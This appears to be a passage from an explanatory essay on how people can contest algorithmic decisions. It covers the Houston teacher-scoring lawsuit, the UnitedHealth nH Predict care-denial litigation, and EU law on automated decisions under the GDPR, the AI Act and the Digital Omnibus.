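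Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a second laboratory can retest a preserved urine sample, but nobody outside SAS could recompute a teacher's score.

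### Why the district would not correct one score

The district admitted that scores could contain mistakes, but explained in a list of frequently asked questions why it would not recalculate a teacher's score. Changing one teacher's information meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and paying for it again. The district added that "this re-analysis has the potential to change all other teachers' reports".

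A local correction to one teacher's score therefore required a global recalculation. When a model compares people with each other, correcting one person's data can change other people's scores, whereas correcting a loan applicant's record affects only that applicant.

Suppose the model compares 100 teachers with their own average, and every standard error is 1. A data error has made one teacher's average growth 2 points too low. Correcting it raises the group average by 0.02, so her score rises by 1.98 and every other teacher's falls by 0.02. A colleague at −1.99 drops to −2.01, which changes that colleague's rating from "below" to "well below", the group the district wants to remove. Houston's comparison was statewide and its calculation was more complicated, so a single correction would probably have shifted the average much less. The opinion does not give the size of any actual change.

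In this example, correcting one number affects a hundred people, even though the formula stays the same and nobody has contested the model. The side effects of editing shared weights, by contrast, come from changing the model itself. The colleague's new score is more accurate than her old one, because the old average contained the error. But she would experience the change as a demotion caused by a stranger's complaint, and she could not check the new score any better than the old one.

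The district's reasons hardly justify leaving known errors in place, though they do justify some care in making corrections. To spread the cost, the district could have collected complaints for a few months and run the analysis once for all of them. To protect colleagues, it could have let a recalculated score count only if it helped the teacher. The cheapest remedy would have been to ignore the disputed score in the teacher's appraisal, which requires no recalculation. The district argued that a hearing officer was free to do this, but Smith found it unbelievable that one would, given the district's policy of removing teachers with low scores.

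Smith was more troubled by the system's "house-of-cards fragility." If one teacher's score depends on everyone's data, she needs all of that data to check it, including the test results of students across the state. A full right to contest her own score would therefore have required giving her access to many other people's records.

### What the teachers won

The district had asked Smith to reject all four of the teachers' claims without a trial. In May 2017, he rejected three and allowed the claim about checking scores to proceed.

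Smith distinguished between whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own formula and whether that formula measured good teaching. The due process claim concerned only the first question. On the second, the teachers argued that it did not, because the scores were volatile, disagreed with other measures and were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. Smith held that even if all this was true, the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results.

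The court therefore rejected the broad challenge to the model but allowed a complaint about checking individual scores to proceed. Yet the remedy Smith described would affect everyone. He wrote that if a public agency makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the court should overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to use the scoring method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended value-added dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

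The lawsuit's direct effect is harder to judge. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and stopped calculating the scores. But it had told the court it was considering value-added models again, including EVAAS, so the settlement at least prevented a return to the old system.

The plaintiffs did not have to prove that any score was wrong, and Smith's opinion does not identify a miscalculated one. Another district using the same software would learn from it only that teachers must have a way to check their results. The outcome did more for future teachers than for those who had already left, because the plaintiffs asked for a ban and did not seek damages. The union's president had identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores, and all of them had resigned, retired or accepted other posts.

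The case took three years and the backing of a union with more than 6,100 members. A single teacher could hardly have afforded the expert who showed that the scores were impossible to reproduce.

### A prediction of when care should end

Many older Americans receive their public health benefits through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage plans. After a stroke or a broken leg, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. For UnitedHealth's plans, a subsidiary called naviHealth manages these stays using a tool called nH Predict.

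In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the families of patients who died allege that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million others to estimate how long the patient will need care and set a target discharge date. They also allege that UnitedHealth uses this prediction in place of doctors' judgment to decide when to stop paying, and that the company disciplines or fires employees who depart from the prediction.

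The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool for planning care. The company says its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. Any case that might end in a denial goes to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's own clinical information. In a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesperson also said that the company uses the tool as a guide and does not make coverage decisions with it.

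The two accounts imply different targets for a challenge. If the physicians decide independently, a wrong denial is the physician's mistake, and changing the tool might achieve little. But if they mostly follow the tool's prediction, a patient who gets a denial overturned leaves its cause in place. (The European right to contest automated decisions raises a similar problem.) The plaintiffs allege that staff refuse requests for the tool's reports, calling them proprietary, which would make it hard for a patient to tell which account is true.

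### How many errors appeals can correct

A patient can appeal a denial to an independent review organisation. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that these reviewers can overturn denials and restore benefits in individual cases. It rejects the plaintiffs' further claim that patients cannot challenge the process behind the denials.

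The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The lawsuit became known for these figures, which come from the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), where the plaintiffs described the tool as having "a 90% error rate". UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says the reversal figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

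Both figures are weak. The plaintiffs state the 90% "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. They take the 0.2% from a report on a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. The reversal rate may also partly reflect how often UnitedHealth prefers to settle, not just how often it admits an error. The plaintiffs themselves allege that the company usually gives up or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches a judge, to prevent the case from being appealed further.

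If the figures did hold, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients would not appeal, and it is unknown how many of their denials would be wrong. The 90% reversal rate cannot be assumed to apply to them, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The table therefore uses several possible values for the number of wrong denials. It counts each reversal as one corrected error and ignores failed appeals. For comparison, the last two columns assume that 10% of patients appeal, with the same reversal rate.

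| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Errors left, 0.2% appeal | Share of errors corrected | Errors left, 10% appeal | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,982 | 0.2% | 8,100 | 10% |
| 50% | 4,990 | 0.4% | 4,500 | 17% |
| 10% | 998 | 1.8% | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 90 | 91% |

With 20 appeals, even a perfect reviewer can correct at most 20 errors, so raising the appeal rate helps far more than raising the reversal rate. But even if one patient in ten appealed and 10% of the unappealed denials were wrong, half of the errors would remain.

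The appeals cannot show which row of the table is correct, so someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. An insurer or regulator could ask independent doctors to review a random sample of 100. If the doctors judged 30 to be wrong, the estimate for all 9,980 would be about 3,000 wrong denials, give or take 900. Such an audit would also find errors without relying on patients to notice them.

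An audit could also compare the mistakes with the tool's predictions. A reviewer who restores a patient's benefits decides only whether the patient needs care, and can do so without knowing what nH Predict predicted. Unless someone collects these decisions and checks them against the predictions, patients could win a thousand appeals without anyone learning whether the tool was at fault.

### What an appeal costs a patient

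Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, injured her leg in a fall in August 2023 and went to a nursing facility after surgery. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after about two weeks, and she appealed. On 26 September the company sent her a second denial, for the following period, and the next day she won her appeal of the first. It denied her care again on 5 October, and this time the reviewer agreed with the company. She lost a further appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation in November, her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again, but she went home because she expected more denials.

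A successful appeal in a case like this covers only part of one patient's stay, because care continues and each new period brings a new decision. A new decision can be justified, since patients recover. But the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instructs staff to issue a new denial after every successful appeal, until the patient gives up or loses. The company denies this.

Patients also have to pay while they wait. Gene Lokken, whose estate gives the case its name, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for a year, around $150,000 in total, after the company rejected his appeals. UnitedHealth says it lacks the information to confirm the amount. A family that cannot pay that much up front has to take the patient home, and winning later cannot make up for the weeks of missed treatment.

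### From individual denials to the tool

The plaintiffs want compensation and an order to stop the practice. They filed a proposed class action, in which a few people would represent everyone in the same position. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they were based on. He let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court must determine whether the company broke that promise by using AI.

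The accuracy of nH Predict is therefore not directly at issue, just as the quality of Houston's formula stopped being an issue in the teachers' case. Whether UnitedHealth breached the contract depends on whether the tool replaced the promised physicians, however well or poorly it predicts. If the plaintiffs win, the company might have to change who makes the decisions without having to improve the tool.

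UnitedHealth tried to keep the dispute local by asking the court to consider first whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. It planned to seek judgment on that question before anyone examined the rest. The court refused because the individual and class-wide issues were too closely connected. Had it agreed, the case might have ended on the files of eight patients, before the plaintiffs could learn how the company used the tool on thousands of others.

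In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, whether they designed it to replace physicians, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversees it (*Order*, 2026). No appeal had given the plaintiffs this information. But Elkins did not order the company to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what the tool was for without being able to test its predictions.

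Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, and no patient could have learned of it from her own denial letter. It does not show that the extra denials were wrong, or that nH Predict, rather than naviHealth's other practices, caused them.

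Contesting a whole system takes a lot of work from both sides. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported that UnitedHealth needed an extra month to collect records going back nearly nine years. The plaintiffs need expert witnesses before they can ask the court to recognise the class.

The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that class members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the physician review they had been promised. Under this theory of damages, nobody has to prove that a particular denial was medically wrong, so people who never appealed could also receive money.

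The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence against this theory. The defence, the filed-rate doctrine, generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. If it succeeds, the plaintiffs can instead seek compensation for the broken promises themselves, which may require more evidence about individual patients.

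According to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company has also reserved the right to argue that the plaintiffs should have completed the individual appeals process before suing. The plaintiffs reply that reaching the highest level of appeal often takes years, and that UnitedHealth pays the few persistent patients before they get there. If a court accepted the company's argument, patients would have to exhaust this local remedy before they could contest the system, and the company could end each attempt by paying that patient's claim.

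As of 12 October 2026, Georgetown Law's litigation tracker listed no judgment and no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action. Three plaintiffs have died since the amended complaint was filed in April 2024, and their estates now represent them.

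## What European law lets people contest

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant can ask how a credit model assessed her without needing a broken contract or a constitutional claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives her rights over decisions that software makes from her personal data. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products. It puts most of its duties on "providers", which supply a system, and "deployers", which use it.

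### Contesting one automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. A bank that refuses loans automatically would probably rely on the contract exception.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide its own safeguards, so a welfare claimant may have different rights from a loan applicant.

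The bank normally has a month to tell a loan applicant what it has done about her request. But Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify which grounds are sufficient, who has to prove what, or when the bank must change its decision. It also doesn't require the bank to re-examine its model, so even if she wins and gets her loan, another applicant with the same record may still be refused.

The word "solely" limits the right further. If a loan officer signs off every refusal, the bank can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 does not apply. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant can rarely see whether the officer thought about her case or just clicked "confirm". UnitedHealth's patients have the same difficulty showing whether a person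 or the model made the decision to end their care.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

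The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Without this ruling, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have owed her an explanation.

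If the applicant successfully contests her score at the agency, the change can help her with every lender that uses it, whereas a reversal by one bank gets her only one loan. But correcting her score does not help other people. The ruling also does not settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, especially if the lender combines the score with its own information.

### What the explanation has to contain

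In February 2025, the Court ruled on how much a company must explain (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little, but the authority enforcing that ruling thought the company had done enough.

The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The words "actually applied" bring this close to a right to a faithful explanation, since a plausible account based on factors the model did not use would not meet the requirement.

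A company also can't refuse to disclose information just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking and may still decide to withhold it from that person. Secrecy like SAS's, which kept Houston's teachers from checking their scores, would have to pass this test.

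The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This form of counterfactual explanation is an odd choice, because the Court also treated the explanation as a way to contest the decision. Counterfactual explanations help people who plan to apply again but don't show that a refusal was wrong. It would be more useful to give people what-if access, which would let them choose the variations themselves.

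Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the three kinds of evidence that they think should reverse a decision. The case is strongest for errors in the record, since the GDPR lets people see their data and have mistakes corrected. Article 22(3) lets an applicant express her point of view, so she can present evidence that the model ignored, though the bank may find it unconvincing. The case is much weaker for disagreement among equally good models. The GDPR does not explicitly give her a right to learn how other models would have judged her, and a right to know what the bank "actually applied" does not obviously extend to models it never used.

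Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the final decision. It applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the decision subject considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 covers the whole list except safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

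Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but not to a second opinion or a new decision, so an applicant who finds a mistake has to get it corrected some other way. If a human made the decision, Article 22(3) may not be available, and she may have to rely on national law, a discrimination claim or the bank's goodwill.

### Contesting the system

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules. Complainants don't need to have been the subject of a decision themselves, so a rival company, a trade union or a former employee of the provider can complain as well as a refused applicant. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling on it.

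A complaint to a data protection authority under the GDPR is narrower, because it has to concern the complainant's own data, but it gives her a stronger position afterwards. She can take the authority to court if it doesn't deal with the complaint, or doesn't report on progress or the outcome within three months. The authority can order an organisation to correct one record, change how it processes everyone's data, or stop the processing, so one person's complaint can lead to the end of a model's use.

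Neither complainants nor most deployers can repair a model that another company built. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. A market surveillance authority that finds a breach can also demand corrective action, which must cover all the affected systems that the provider has made available in the EU. A fault found at one bank could therefore lead to a correction at every bank that uses the same product.

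However, this route requires a breach of the Act, and a bad rule may not be one. The Act sets requirements on areas including data quality, risk management and accuracy. A credit model could meet them and still count parental leave against applicants in a way many people would call unfair. Someone who objects to that rule may need to rely on discrimination law or raise the objection with the bank.

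Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit organisation complain or sue on a person's behalf if she gives it a mandate. Countries may also allow organisations to act without a mandate, and in 2022 the Court of Justice accepted such a lawsuit by a German consumer federation against Meta. The federation did not have to name any affected user. Such lawsuits also spare decision subjects from confronting an organisation they depend on. But Article 80 does not let an organisation claim compensation for people who have not given it a mandate.

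Consumer organisations can also use the EU's directive on representative actions, which covers the GDPR and now the AI Act. They can seek orders against unlawful practices and, where the law provides for it, compensation for consumers. The directive protects people as consumers, so it suits someone refused a loan better than a worker treated badly by a scheduling system.

| Route | Who can start it | Target | What it can change | Applies from |
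|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision (GDPR Article 22) | Decision subject | One output | That decision | May 2018 |
| Explanation (AI Act Article 86) | Decision subject | None, but it supplies grounds | Nothing directly | August 2026, with doubts |
| Complaint about personal data (GDPR Article 77) | Person whose data is involved | One record or a whole practice | Anything from one record to a ban on the processing | May 2018 |
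| Complaint about a breach (AI Act Article 85) | Anyone with grounds | The system or how someone uses it | Possible correction, withdrawal or recall | August 2026 |
| Corrective action (AI Act Article 20) | Provider | The system | Every copy of the system | December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Representation (GDPR Article 80) | Non-profit organisation, sometimes without a mandate | One decision or a whole practice | The practice, with compensation if people give a mandate | May 2018 |

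### Overriding an output and stopping a system

The AI Act also relies on people inside the organisation to catch mistakes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and avoid trusting it too much. Article 14 distinguishes two powers to intervene: overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular situation, and they can interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

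An override changes one decision. Suppose a bank's model handles 1,000 applications a month and wrongly refuses 30 parents because of their parental leave. A loan officer catches 24 of these refusals each month and approves the loans. Over a year she corrects 288 refusals and misses 72. The second year will be no better if the applications stay the same, because the rule that produces the refusals is still in place. Her corrections may also hide the fault, since fewer parents complain and the bank's final decisions look better than the model's.

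Stopping the system ends the wrongful refusals, but it also halts the other 970 decisions each month. A manager will rarely do that over 3% of cases, particularly if somebody is already fixing most of them by hand. And when the bank switches the model back on, it will apply the same rule. Global contestability requires a way to correct the model, and neither power in Article 14 lets the overseer do that.

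Other parts of the Act can connect an override to a correction. Deployers must monitor their systems. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Providers must collect information about how their systems perform after sale. But 288 overrides lead to a repair only if somebody records them, notices that they share a cause and reports it. Article 14 doesn't require the officer to write down why she disagreed with the model. A bank could make up for this with an internal rule, for example that ten overrides for the same reason trigger a review of the model.

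### Which rules already apply

Many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on human oversight, corrective action by providers and the duties of deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

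The rights to complain and to get an explanation kept their original start date, 2 August 2026. A complaint must allege a breach, but most of the duties that a credit-scoring company could breach do not apply for another 12 months. For now, a complaint has to concern rules that already apply, such as the Act's bans on certain uses of AI.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a bank could argue that its model isn't legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, whose wording allows both readings.

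The Act also exempts older systems. If a provider put a system on the market before the new rules apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. New copies of the system are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption does not extend to the Act's bans, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. As worded, the exemption could also deny people an explanation under Article 86.

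The exemption creates an incentive to leave faulty models in place. A bank that answers complaints about parental leave by overriding refusals one at a time can keep an old model outside the Act. If it redesigns the model to remove the fault, it may bring the whole system under the Act's requirements. The strength of this incentive depends on which changes count as significant. Rewriting one rule may not qualify, but the wider redesigns that complaints about a whole model tend to prompt are more likely to.

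### Whether individual rights can control systems

The lawyers, designers and officials who work with these rules disagree about how much to expect of one person's complaint. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. Each expert created their own categories to sort 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting AI decisions. They then discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect fraud, from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional claimant whom the algorithm had flagged. Finally, they explored a map of the academic literature.

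The experts often put the explanation cards into a single group with a name like "transparency", but they split the contestation cards among appeals, judicial remedies, correction of data, audits and control. Some had never heard the word "contestability", and one preferred "redress". This disagreement over terms matters in practice because a lawyer may take "contest" to mean going to court, while a designer may take it to mean clicking a button on a screen.

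Schmude and colleagues distinguish individual contestation, in which people challenge decisions that affect them, from collective contestation, in which people jointly make a broader challenge. They separately distinguish judicial channels from non-judicial ones, such as mediation or an ombudsperson.

A challenge is individual or collective depending on who brings it, and local or global depending on what it can correct. Individual challenges are often local and collective ones are often global, but they don't have to be. One person can complain about a whole system under Article 85, and a thousand people can jointly ask for separate payments that leave the model unchanged.

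The experts saw individual contestation as a way to judge whether a particular decision is acceptable, and collective action as a better way to challenge a system's overall suitability. They reasoned that people who contest decisions about themselves mostly pursue their own interests. Individual rights are also of little use when the problem is the policy behind a system, for example when an agency directs its fraud checks disproportionately at vulnerable people. Even if a claimant proves that she is innocent, the agency will keep checking people like her. Some experts thought that class actions could challenge such patterns, but that the EU had not explored them enough.

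The study collected informed opinions from experts, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, and used a fictional claimant to stand in for the people such systems flag. Because it did not measure results, it can show how some specialists think about the routes but not which route corrects more errors.

There is still a good case for individual rights. The decision subject often knows something no auditor could find, such as that a recorded debt isn't hers. She also doesn't have to persuade an authority or a campaign group that her problem deserves priority. The two judgments on credit scoring began when one person was refused a loan and another was refused a cheap phone contract, and each judgment produced a rule that companies across the EU must follow.

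Those judgments spread a right to better explanations, but the Court did not order SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet to change a scoring formula, and neither case required it to decide whether a score was accurate. Individual lawsuits can thus have very wide legal effects without correcting a model.

Regulators and collective action can help when individuals lack the information or money to contest a system themselves. An authority can compare thousands of decisions and demand technical documents. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain these documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. But regulators may lack staff or political support, and the postponement of the high-risk rules means people must wait longer for authorities to enforce them. An audit may also find a system acceptable on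 average while leaving individual mistakes uncorrected.

Schmude and colleagues recommend combining oversight by a regulator with direct challenges by decision subjects, which seems right if the two are connected. A hundred complaints about parental leave are more useful to a regulator than a hundred separate reversals, if somebody collects them. One expert feared that institutions offering proper contestation would be overwhelmed by requests. If many requests have the same cause, correcting the model would reduce their number, so the volume of complaints is partly an argument for global redress.

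People can also use their individual rights to gather evidence for a collective case. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights as workers. One driver's records may show little, but a union can compare many drivers' records to look for patterns in pay or dismissals.

A second part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, could make this harder. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal included a rewrite of Article 22 that might have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in March that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had dropped this rewrite from its draft. The draft kept a new ground for refusing access requests, which applies if an organisation can demonstrate an "abusive intention".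 EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or meant to check whether processing is lawful. Without such a clause, an employer might try to portray coordinated requests by union members as abuse.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explained the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position. On 17 November, Muna Turki reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a European Trade Union Institute study had found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. The changes were still only planned at that point, so Article 22 and the right of access continue to apply unchanged.
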